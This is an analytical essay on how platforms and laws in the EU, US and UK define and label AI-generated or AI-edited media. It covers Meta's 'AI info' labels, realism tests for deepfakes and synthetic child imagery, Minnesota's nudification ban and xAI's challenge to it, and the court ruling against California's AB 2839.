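Photographers soon found Meta's AI label on pictures they had taken themselves. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that in tests by the photography site PetaPixel, Photoshop's generative fill tool triggered the label even when the edit covered only a "tiny speck". Meta later confirmed the problem in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on synthetic media. Content with minor AI edits had received the label, which surprised many of the people who made it.

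Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July, and people could click on it for more detail. The new wording was more accurate, but PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) points out that it did not change which images received a label. A retouched wedding photograph still carried the same label in the feed as a wholly generated one.

Meta's next change, in September 2024, was to label AI-edited and AI-generated content differently. For content that AI tools had only edited, the label moved from the post itself to the post's menu, where a viewer has to look for it, according to Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label in AI-edited or modified images*. Generated content kept the visible label. Meta may have adjusted the system since that article.

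Meta's final arrangement satisfied photographers better, but it treats editing as less serious than generation. It would put the label for the landlord's edited picture of an unlocked fire exit in the menu, while a generated sunset, which misleads hardly anyone, would be labeled on the post itself.

The drafters of the EU code also had trouble with this distinction. Their first draft separated fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content, which included human work with AI material added, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The second draft dropped the split, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports. The final version has one icon for generated content, another for modified content, and a basic icon to which a deployer can add text. The law firm Philip Lee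 gives a photograph of an empty apartment furnished with AI as an example of modified content. Unlike the street behind the car, the furniture changes the appearance of the thing for sale.

### Labelling only the altered part

A "modified" icon leaves people wondering what changed. A more precise proposal is to label only the altered part. The EU code partly allows for this, since its detection tools may show how much of a file an AI system changed and where.

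A map of the changed areas works well for a photograph with one local edit. The tenant's 12-million-pixel picture divides into 46,875 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Recording whether the AI tool changed each square takes one bit, so the whole map takes up less than 6 kilobytes. For the erased padlock, it would highlight roughly 940 squares in a patch over the door. The fire inspector could see at once which part of the picture to ask about, without needing software to determine whether a missing padlock mattered.

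Part labels also suit video that has a distinct generated segment. Suppose an hour-long documentary contains 12 seconds of generated footage. A label shown only at the start is lost when somebody clips those 12 seconds. A label shown during the segment stays with the clip, and clips of the genuine footage don't carry a misleading label. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to show the label at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, and encourage them to show it during the fake part too.

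Mapping the changes is harder when an image model redraws the whole picture to change one corner. Tiny differences appear everywhere, so the provider has to ignore those below some threshold. If it ignores average shifts of fewer than 10 steps out of 255, the map will leave out much of the background noise, but it may also miss a subtle change to someone's expression.

Some misleading images and videos have no altered part to highlight. The joined clips deceive through the order of two genuine recordings. A map could mark the cut, but interviews are full of cuts, so the mark would not reveal the deception. Cropping also leaves nothing to highlight, because the removed area is no longer in the picture. In these cases, an edit list or access to the originals is more useful than a map.

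The map fails for a mixed soundtrack for a different reason. Digital audio is stored as a sequence of numbers, and mixing two sounds adds their numbers together. If the candidate's genuine voice has the value 0.30 at some instant and generated applause has 0.12, the finished file contains 0.42. A mix of 0.25 and 0.17 would give the same value. Software can estimate the two sources, but the file doesn't keep them separate, and every moment of the recording contains both.

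Labelling that stretch "AI audio" would also make people doubt the speech, which is real. A specific description, such as "applause generated with AI", works better. Philip Lee gives a similar example, a basic icon with the text "voices generated with". This approach depends on the person who made the mix knowing which tracks were synthetic and admitting it, because a listener cannot check the description from the mix alone.

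Prose can be easy or nearly impossible to divide into human and machine parts. A chatbot's summary above a reporter's article is a separate block, so it can be labelled clearly. But if a reporter writes a 20-word sentence, a chatbot replaces eight of the words, and the reporter then rewrites three of those eight, highlighting the remaining five would produce scattered coloured words that readers could not interpret. One of the five might be "only", which could change the meaning of the whole sentence.

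Counting the words a chatbot wrote can miss its contribution altogether. If the chatbot proposes the argument, structure and examples but the reporter writes every sentence, the highlighted share is zero. Almost everything is highlighted when the reporter dictates detailed notes and the chatbot turns them into sentences, even though the reporting and opinions are human. Text watermarks can't measure who contributed the ideas either, because they record patterns in word choice, and they need a fairly long passage.

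The EU mostly avoids the question of mixed origin in newspapers by exempting text from labelling if it has had a proper human review and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the article. A publisher that uses AI to shorten approved stories for a phone app may need another review or a label. Labelling the whole story as condensed by AI would be clearer than highlighting the changed words.

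## Drawings, cartoons and invented people

A picture made entirely by an image model has no altered part to highlight, but most laws still cover it only if it looks real. This condition, the realism element, keeps a definition from covering cartoons, paintings and game graphics. Indiana's law on sexual images lacks this element, so Mohlin argued that it would cover a digital cartoon of Henry Kissinger as readily as a convincing forgery.

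Legislatures have worded the element in different ways.

| Law | Wording | What the viewer must take the content for | Which viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child imagery law, 2003 | "indistinguishable" | A picture of an actual minor | An ordinary person |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | "indistinguishable" | An authentic picture of the person | A reasonable person |
| Minnesota nudification law, 2026 | "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" | A picture of the person's own body | A reasonable person |
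| California AB 2839 | "falsely appear" | An authentic record | A reasonable person |
| EU AI Act | "falsely appear" | Something authentic or truthful | "A person" |
| UK law on pseudo-photographs | "appears to be a photograph" | A photograph | Not specified |

Read literally, "indistinguishable" is the strictest wording, because it compares the picture with a genuine one. A generated photograph of a politician might show a sixth finger, half hidden behind a glass. Most people who scroll past will think it is real, but anyone who studies it beside a genuine photograph can tell the two apart, so the maker could argue that the law doesn't cover it. A law that depends on how the picture appears would probably still cover it.

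Even an experiment might not settle whether people can tell a fake from a genuine photograph. Suppose an expert witness shows 1,000 people the two side by side, and 700 correctly pick out the fake. Those who see no difference will still guess right half the time, so if a share k of the group really sees the difference, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/2. This equals 0.7 when k is 0.4, which means 60 percent of the group could not tell, and both sides could cite the experiment.

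In its 2003 law on child imagery, Congress loosened the term "indistinguishable" by defining it as "virtually indistinguishable", meaning that an ordinary person would conclude that the picture shows an actual minor. The TAKE IT DOWN Act includes no such definition, though a court could reach much the same result through the Act's "reasonable person" standard.

The "would believe" test has the opposite weakness. As people get used to image models, a reasonable person may stop believing any surprising picture of a celebrity, however realistic it is. A law that depends on belief would then cover fewer fakes each year, even if the fakes were just as realistic. A test that compares pictures avoids this problem because doubt about pictures in general does not make a particular fake easier to tell from a real photograph.

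### Whose eyes count

American laws mostly refer to a reasonable person, meaning a sensible adult as imagined by a judge or jury. The EU definition refers only to "a person", which the European Commission reads broadly. A chatbot provider may consider what an average person would realize, but point 115 of the Commission's guidelines rejects that approach for deep fakes. Deployers have to consider everyone they can reasonably foresee in the audience, including children, the elderly and people who know little about AI. Misleading only that part of the audience "may suffice" to make the content a deep fake.

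Suppose a town council posts a generated video of Santa Claus landing his sleigh on the roof of the real town hall. Of 1,000 viewers, 100 are under seven, and 80 of them believe it. Nine of the other 900 also believe it, so 89 viewers, or 8.9 percent, are fooled. A court would not find that a reasonable person was deceived, but under point 115 the 80 small children could be enough.

But the guidelines also exclude from the definition of deep fakes subjects that defy the laws of nature, such as dragons and elephants driving cars, provided that they "have no potential to mislead". Flying reindeer defy the laws of nature, but they do mislead five-year-olds. The Commission doesn't treat talking mice in a cheese advertisement as a deep fake, which suggests that impossible subjects are usually excluded. That reading is sensible for Santa too, because a child who cannot read would get little from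 an "AI-generated" label.

The audience rule makes more sense for depictions of events that could really happen. If a generated video shows a tiger loose in a named local park, adults might notice that its stripes shift between frames, but children and some older viewers would be frightened. An advertiser who can foresee that such people will see the video has good reason to label it.

### Invented children in American law

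American courts' longest experience with realistic pictures of people who don't exist comes from cases about sexual images of children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of children, mainly because making them involves abusing a child. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to images that only appeared to show a minor.

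In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down that extension, relying on the reasoning in *Ferber*, because a picture made without a child does not record a crime and its production has no victim. The government argued that abusers could use such pictures to groom children, and that once computer images looked real, prosecutors would struggle to prove that any image showed a real child. The Court held that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. It also doubted that people would risk prosecution by photographing real children if computer images were a perfect substitute.

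The 2003 revision of the law required a closer likeness and excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings from the "indistinguishable" test. It also gave defendants a defense if they could prove that no actual minor was used to make the image. That defense does not apply to pictures altered to show an identifiable child.

Requiring a closer likeness did little to answer the Court's objection that no real child was involved. The defense comes closer to answering it, but Congress did not foresee the question of whether training an image model on photographs, some of them of real children, counts as using an actual minor. That question is unsettled, and a defendant who downloaded the model probably couldn't prove what was in its training data.

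A separate provision, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, covers obscene depictions "of any kind", including drawings and cartoons. The minor depicted need not exist, and the image need not be realistic as long as it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value.

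The Eighth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, applied this provision in *United States v. Seaton*, where the defendant argued that his anime images showed no real children. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children". In March 2026 his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, which they said concerned a hand-drawn cartoon with "no real or real looking person" (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

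In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors alleged that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can run on their own computers, to create hyper-realistic sexual images of young children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with sending some to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that dismissal in August 2026.

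The result follows from three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) gives people a right to possess obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) makes an exception for images of actual children. *Free Speech Coalition* rejected the government's arguments for treating virtual children the same way, so the *Osborne* exception does not cover them. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) summarizes the holding as protecting home possession of AI-made images that do not depict a particular child. The holding does not protect distribution.

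The judges accepted that AI images can now be "virtually indistinguishable" from images of actual abuse, but this made no difference under the existing precedents. A photorealistic image of an invented child has the same legal status as a cartoon when someone possesses it at home. A legislature can write a test based on appearance, but the constitutional line still depends on whether a real child was involved.

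That line has become harder to apply since 2002. A person who keeps genuine abuse photographs can now plausibly say that software made them, and the pictures alone may not disprove it. Because the production charge survived, the ruling may also allow a man to be punished for making a picture at home that he has a right to keep there. A concurring judge agreed that precedent dictated the outcome but called for new guidance from the Supreme Court, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also argues that the Court needs to clarify the law for generative AI.

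### Britain's pseudo-photographs and tracings

British law applies whether or not the child in an image exists. Since 1994, the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered a "pseudo-photograph", an image made with computer graphics or by any other means that "appears to be a photograph". If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's.

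This test concerns whether an image appears to be a photograph, and an image can appear to be one even to a viewer who knows that nobody in it exists. Growing public scepticism therefore doesn't weaken this test as it weakens a "would believe" test. A defendant also could not escape liability by showing that the model had never seen the child in the image, because the child need not be real.

A 2008 amendment extended the law to tracings and other images derived from photographs. Without it, someone could trace an illegal photograph and lawfully possess the drawing. Parliament used an origin test because a pencil tracing doesn't look like a photograph. The amendment's wording is also broad enough to cover cartoons that software makes from photographs.

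The remaining images, including cartoons drawn from imagination, fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must be pornographic, it must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must show one of a list of sexual subjects. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with five for possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph.

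In the British scheme, realism therefore affects which offence applies and how severe it is, while in the American scheme it can determine whether there is any offence. American legislators could not simply copy the British approach, because a ban on possessing drawings at home would conflict with *Stanley*. But grading by realism could work for milder rules. For instance, a platform might have to remove a photorealistic fake of a private person at once, but review a stylised one only after a complaint.

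### Stylised and labelled forgeries

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a "digital forgery" must be indistinguishable from an authentic picture when a reasonable person views it as a whole.

Suppose a student uses an image model to make a nude picture of a classmate in the style of a Japanese comic and sends it round the school. Her face, hair and tattoo are recognizable, and she is humiliated. But nobody would mistake the picture for a photograph, so it is almost certainly not a digital forgery. The classmate would have to rely on school discipline or harassment laws.

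If he instead makes a photorealistic fake and then runs it through a cartoon filter, the argument is less one-sided, because people also put genuine photographs through such filters. A filtered fake might be impossible to tell from a filtered photograph of her, and a prosecutor could argue that the filtered photograph is still an authentic depiction. A court might well reject that argument if the filter removed most of the detail. If the filter only softens the skin or warms the colours, the prosecutor should win, since many real photographs look like that.

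An openly labelled fake is a more important case. If the student posts a photorealistic fake with "AI-generated" written across the corner, he can argue that the Act requires viewing the picture "as a whole", including the label, and that anyone who reads the label can distinguish the picture from an authentic one. That reading would let a harasser avoid criminal liability by adding a label, which the next person to share the image could crop out. It would also make the victim's protection depend on whether people were deceived, although seeing one's own naked likeness passed around is an injury even if nobody thinks it is genuine.

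The comparison is better read as applying only to the picture, not to the writing on it. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill that the Senate passed in 2024 to let victims sue, used nearly the same definition but added that an image still counts when a label or its context indicates that it is not authentic. A defendant could point out that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks this sentence, though wording in a different bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant.

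The doubt matters less for platforms. They have had to operate a removal process since 19 May 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026). A moderator who receives a complaint about a labelled fake has little reason to leave it online.

The EU definition has a similar problem if a visible label stops a picture from falsely appearing authentic. The labelled picture is then not a deep fake and needs no label, but removing the label makes it a deep fake again. The duty to label only makes sense if the deployer judges the picture as it would look without the label.

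### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota has moved the target from people who publish fake nudes to companies whose tools make them. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture. The definition has two conditions:

- An altered or generated image shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable individual did not.
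- The result looks real enough to convince a reasonable person that the body part is that individual's own.

The law exempts tools that require the user's own technical or artistic skill. A penalty can reach $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue.

Minnesota's realism condition is easier to meet than the TAKE IT DOWN Act's. A picture with a sixth finger would meet it, as long as the body looked like the depicted woman's. But a literal reader could object that nobody who knows what the tool does would believe the body is hers, least of all the user who requested the picture. The condition works only if the reasonable person is someone who sees the picture without knowing how it was made. The state's lawyers presumably intend that, though the text doesn't specify it.

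The term "intimate part" causes more trouble. The law borrows it from the state's criminal code, where it means "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast", as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes it in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). There, the list helps define sexual assault by touching. Touching a stranger's inner thigh is plainly a violation, but inner thighs are often visible at a beach or a marathon. Minnesota's earlier law on sexual deepfakes covers only the genitals, pubic area, anus and exposed female nipple, and the federal Act likewise requires the parts to be uncovered.

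The borrowed list does not require nudity or distinguish men from women. Suppose an online shop offers a virtual fitting room, where a customer uploads a photograph of herself in jeans to see how she would look in a swimsuit. The tool generates a realistic inner thigh that the original did not show. The new picture meets both conditions, even though she wanted it, nobody else will see it, and she isn't nude in it. Ten such customers would expose the shop to penalties of up to $5 million.

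xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, sued in July. It runs Grok Imagine, a tool that generates and edits pictures. The company accepts that the state has an interest in preventing fake nudes of real people, but it argues that the law also covers pictures without any nudity, makes no exception for consent or for artistic and medical uses, and punishes companies that try to stop misuse. Its examples include politicians in a reflecting pool and in a boxing ring.

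The state answered in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which compares a competitive swimmer who chose to appear in a Speedo with a fully clothed person whom software has put into one. The state objects only to the second picture, because the person never chose to show that part of the body. This is the best argument for the wide list, since for someone edited into a bikini to embarrass her, nudity would differ only in degree.

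The same argument weakens the case for having no consent exception. If the wrong is showing a body part that somebody did not choose to show, the fitting-room customer has not been wronged. The state's lawyers reply that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. But the customer would have to buy the swimsuit before taking a photograph in it, and a patient who wants to see the likely result of breast surgery cannot photograph it in advance.

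The state argues that the second condition, realism, excludes parody because parody doesn't pass for fact. Yet its lawyers also suggest that someone who wants a satirical picture of a shirtless politician could make it in Photoshop, where the fake would be easier to identify. The maker wouldn't need to change tools if the realism condition already protected the picture. A skilled Photoshop user can also make a fake that nobody would detect, and the technical-skill exemption would leave it outside the law.

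The courts have decided very little about the wording. In *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused an emergency order on 31 July because the company had waited almost three months to sue. On 4 September the same judge, Donovan Frank, refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. He again cited the delay and found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

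On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts normally consider the challenger's chance of winning before granting such an order, so the judges probably saw some merit in xAI's case. It isn't publicly known whether that had to do with the inner thigh, the missing consent exception or something else.

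Minnesota has asked the federal courts to let the state's Supreme Court interpret "intimate part" if its meaning matters to the case. A narrow interpretation, limited to uncovered parts, would keep virtual fitting rooms legal and still cover the fake nudes that victims described to legislators, but it would not protect someone whose photograph is edited to show them in a bikini. The legislature could protect that person by leaving the list of intimate parts unchanged and adding an exception for consent, which a company could check more easily for a customer's own photograph than for a stranger's.

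### What "existing" means in the EU definition

Both conditions in Minnesota's definition require an identifiable individual. The EU definition has a looser requirement, that the content resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". The European Commission treats resemblance and existence as separate criteria, and a deep fake must meet both.

The Commission treats content as resembling its subject only if the two are highly similar. The deployer must compare them objectively, considering factors such as how far the content reproduces the subject's distinctive features. A generated video of a politician with her own face and voice easily meets this standard.

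A person or thing meets the existence requirement if it "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". The Commission's definition of "persons" therefore includes realistic AI-generated avatars and personas, and the Commission thinks fully AI-generated actors in a film are likely to mislead the audience. A sphinx over the Eiffel Tower does not meet the requirement because sphinxes cannot exist, although the tower does.

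Suppose a hospital's brochure shows an AI-generated picture of a nurse who looks real but doesn't exist, and patients will assume that she works there. The picture is a deep fake on the Commission's reading. If "existing" has its ordinary meaning, the picture probably isn't a deep fake, unless the ward behind her resembles a real one.

Several arguments favour the wide reading:

- The Act's aims include reducing deception and manipulation, and an invented nurse can deceive patients as well as a copied one can.
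- The definition covers "events", yet the worst fakes show events that never happened. If an event had to be real, a generated video of an invented riot might escape.
- The word "resembles" requires only similarity. Any realistic human face resembles existing persons in general, even if it is nobody's face in particular.

The argument about events is weaker than it looks. An invented riot usually takes place in a recognizable street or involves recognizable police uniforms, so the content resembles an existing place or objects. An invented riot in an invented town would fall outside the definition, but it deceives people much less.

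The argument from "resembles" reads the word too broadly. If a face resembles existing persons merely by looking human, then every realistic picture resembles something that exists, and the word "existing" has no effect. The drafters would not have needed "existing" to exclude unrealistic pictures, because the requirement that content falsely appear authentic already does that. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make a word useless.

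The Commission's two criteria also fit together badly. A deployer can compare content with "the simulated subject" when that subject is a politician. The invented nurse is not based on a real person, so there are no distinctive features to compare. The hospital would have to compare her with nurses in general, which is in effect a judgement about realism.

Other language versions, which have equal legal force, make the wide reading harder to defend. The German text uses *wirklichen* ("real" or "actual") for "existing" and *Einrichtungen* (institutions or facilities) for "entities", whereas the Commission reads "entities" as animals and other living beings. A generated video of an invented bear in an invented forest might be a deep fake under the guidelines, but a reader of the German text would struggle to fit the bear into its list.

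The wide reading is therefore plausible as policy but strained as an interpretation, especially for people. The EU's Court of Justice tends to be cautious about extending penalties beyond what a text clearly covers, and the maximum fine for breaking the labelling duty is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for most companies. But the Court also often gives great weight to a law's purpose, and the purpose of this law is easy to state. Labelling the nurse would be the safer choice for a hospital, though a regulator would have a better test case in a fake of a real person.

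### Cartoons that people believe

The Commission gives an AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event as an example of something that is not a deep fake. The cartoon resembles an existing event, so it must fall outside the definition because it doesn't falsely appear authentic or truthful.

Content can qualify under either word in "authentic or truthful", though, and the Commission explains the two separately. Authenticity concerns whether the content is what it purports to be, including how it came about, while truthfulness concerns whether what it represents is factually correct. People can believe that what a cartoon shows is true, even though the cartoon cannot pass for a recording.

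Courtroom sketches are the clearest example. Where judges ban cameras, newspapers publish drawings instead. Suppose a news site uses AI to produce a pastel sketch of a real defendant grinning at the victim's family, when he actually sat with his head down. Readers will believe that he grinned, even though nobody will mistake the sketch for a photograph, because sketches of trials normally record what an artist saw. The sketch appreciably resembles an existing person and falsely appears truthful, so on the text of Article 3(60) it is a deep fake. It may also falsely appear authentic, since readers will assume that an artist was in the room.

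The cartoon in the Commission's example differs because viewers presumably treat it as an illustration of something that really happened. The exclusion should therefore depend on what viewers expect from a drawing in its setting, as the Commission's general test suggests, and not on drawing style alone. None of the American wordings in the table above would cover the court sketch as easily. California's "authentic record" comes closest, because a court sketch is a kind of record.

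### Replicas and synthetic performers

American states have mostly dealt with realistic depictions of people in advertising and entertainment through laws on digital replicas of particular individuals. A 2024 California law on performers' contracts defines a replica as a "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as the voice or likeness of an individual. New York's 2021 law on dead performers originally covered only performances so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe the individual had given them. These laws depend mainly on permission, so an actor who agrees to a replica on proper terms has no complaint, whether or not audiences know about it.

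New York took the opposite approach to invented people. Since June 2026, advertisers in the state must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" that they know is in an advertisement. The definition covers an asset made with generative AI or a software algorithm and intended to give the impression of a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Advertisements for films, television programmes and games are exempt if they use the performer as the work itself does.

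Replica laws cover pictures of identifiable people, which the New York rule excludes. A replica law protects the person copied. The New York rule covers invented people, so it instead serves viewers, who may want to know that the satisfied customer in an advertisement has never used the product, and human performers, whose work the invented person replaces.

The synthetic-performer rule requires a carmaker to disclose that it invented the driver in an advertisement with an image model. If the carmaker instead uses an AI replica of a famous actor, with his permission, the rule doesn't apply, because viewers recognize him. The replica may well mislead them more, since they know the actor and will assume that he sat in the car. The EU definition would cover both drivers on the Commission's reading, and the actor even on the narrowest reading.

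New York's wording also shows that a legislature can explicitly cover invented people. This counts slightly against the Commission's interpretation of "existing", since the EU could have written something similar.

It is hard to invent a face that resembles nobody. Suppose that one person in a million looks enough like a given invented face for acquaintances to confuse the two. A country of 340 million people would then have about 340 lookalikes. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has roughly 160,000 members, so the chance that at least one of them is a lookalike is about 15 percent. If a campaign uses 20 invented faces, the chance that at least one member resembles one of them rises to about 96 percent.

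"Recognizable" has to mean that viewers would actually think of the performer, which they rarely would if the actor were unknown. If a lookalike were enough, nearly every large campaign would contain somebody's replica, and the advertiser could not find out whose. The word "performer" creates another gap, because an invented driver who happens to look exactly like a well-known senator is not recognizable as a performer. The rule therefore requires the advertiser to disclose that the driver is synthetic, even though viewers would think they were watching the real senator sell cars.

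## Definitions that turn on deception, harm or intent

New York's advertising rule applies to a synthetic driver in a car advertisement even if he misleads nobody. That is tolerable when the carmaker can comply by adding a few words to the screen. A law that bans media or punishes people for sharing it needs a narrower definition, because one based only on how someone made a file would also cover film scenes, retouched portraits and jokes. Legislators usually try to exclude these by adding a condition about the media's effect on people or its maker's state of mind.

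| Condition | Harmless media it spares | What someone has to establish | Harmful media it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | A cleaned-up recording of a real speech | What really happened | A genuine clip with a false caption |
| Likely harm | A silly fake that costs nobody anything | How viewers will react | A fake that makes a bad candidate look heroic |
| Intent to deceive | A film scene or a parody | What the maker was thinking | A joke that strangers take seriously |

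American election laws combine the conditions of deception, harm and intent in many ways. *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, by the lawyer Shapanka, found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

### Intent in Texas, good faith in India, neither in the EU

The Texas election law of 2019 makes intent to deceive part of its definition of a "deep fake video", which excludes harmless media. A director who stages a fictional arrest and a comedian who clones a senator's voice don't mean to deceive anyone, so neither has made a deep fake video or needs a disclaimer. Intent to influence the result of an election is enough for the crime, so the law covers fakes that flatter a candidate as well as those that smear one.

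A definition that depends on the maker's intent can miss deception by someone else who reuses the video. Suppose a stranger downloads the comedian's video, cuts off the title and posts it as news. The comedian did not intend to deceive, and the stranger intended to deceive but did not create the video. Texas has no case against either of them unless a court treats cutting off the title as creating a new video.

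Texas's limit to video excludes still images as well as cloned telephone calls. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, a user of the social network X, generated images of police forcefully arresting Donald Trump. X Corp. cites them in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in a case about a Californian law, as an example of media that is hard to classify. The Texas law wouldn't cover them, no matter how many voters they fooled.

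Under India's definition, motive matters only in the exclusion for good-faith editing, so a video can count as synthetic without proof of a bad motive.

Under point 114 of the European Commission's guidelines, the EU's test for a deep fake is objective, so it does not matter whether the deployer meant to mislead. A hospital that believes nobody would mistake its AI-generated nurse for an employee must still label it if patients would make that mistake. An objective test suits this duty because deployers must assess alone, before publication, whether it applies, and because the consequence is a label rather than a ban.

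The table applies the definitions from Texas, California (AB 2839) and the EU to five clips and pictures, assuming that they look real and meet conditions such as timing.

| Media | Texas, 2019 | California AB 2839 | EU deep fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parody advertisement in a candidate's cloned voice, titled as parody | No | Yes, without the state's disclaimer | Probably |
| A supporter's generated video of a candidate carrying a child out of a flood | Yes, if the supporter meant to deceive | No | Yes |
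| A generated video of a candidate reading aloud posts she really wrote | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| A genuine clip that stops before the speaker finishes the sentence | Probably not | Unclear | No, if nobody used AI |
| Generated photographs of a candidate's arrest | No | Unclear | Yes |

The third and fourth cases are real. The free-speech group FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), filed in the same Californian case, cites news reports of a Senate Republican attack advertisement that used a deepfake of James Talarico and his own words. The clipped sentence comes from a five-second video of the vice-presidential candidate JD Vance, which a Harris campaign account posted in August 2024. In it, he says that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". X Corp. points out that the clip ends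 just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump".

### Kohls v. Bonta

California's AB 2839 combined all three conditions, and a federal court has ruled on it at length. The case began with a video that Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published on 26 July 2024. It imitates a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, in which an AI clone of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839 and a companion law for platforms, AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Los Angeles lawyer who posts about politics, brought similar suits.

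Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against it on 29 August 2025. He gives his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

The law banned digital media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person from election advertising in two main situations:

- It portrayed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, in a way "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects" of the candidate.
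- It showed officials, ballots, voting machines or polling places in a way reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in an election's outcome.

Anyone who received the content could sue for damages and legal fees, even against a person who had only reposted it.

The judge found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. American courts strike down most laws that restrict speech because of its content, and this one covered only false speech on certain topics, such as candidates and voting equipment. It discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It discriminated by speaker because candidates posting about themselves, and broadcasters, could publish deceptive content with a disclaimer, while people like Kohls could do so only if their work was satire or parody.

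The finding on viewpoint is the hardest for a drafter to answer. Legislators presumably added the condition of likely harm to spare trivial fakes, but it also made the law discriminate by viewpoint. The judge cited *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), in which another federal appeals court rejected a law against "derogatory" reports about candidates. Texas's phrase about influencing the result would have avoided the viewpoint objection, but not the objection about content.

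Any of these findings triggers strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from political deepfakes, citing among other things the New Hampshire calls, which urged people not to vote. But he thought the state had not shown that narrower measures would fail. Defamation, privacy and copyright law already gave some victims a remedy, and the state could have tried fact-checking, public education or rules limited to false information about voting.

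Both sides had experts on whether corrections work. California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which let users of X attach corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok as solutions that already operate at scale. That evidence is about social media, and a note on X does not help a voter who hears a cloned voice on the telephone, which was the state's best example of harm.

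### The defence of AB 2839

The state's main argument was that the law regulated only media that purported to be an authentic record. On this view, officials had to judge only whether a recording was what it seemed to be, not the political opinions in it, and the law did not cover obvious jokes. The distinction is a good one, because whether Harris recorded the words "diversity hire" is a question of fact, separate from the opinion they express.

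Early in the case, California's lawyers said a voter who came across the Harris video could have concluded it was real. At the final hearing, they would not say whether the law covered it. The judge acknowledged that every law has marginal cases, but this video had prompted the lawsuit, and he took the lawyers' refusal to answer as a sign that nobody could tell what the law covered.

The state also compared AB 2839 to laws against fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment allows. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the comparison because fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, and only the person defamed can sue for defamation. AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and it let almost anyone sue.

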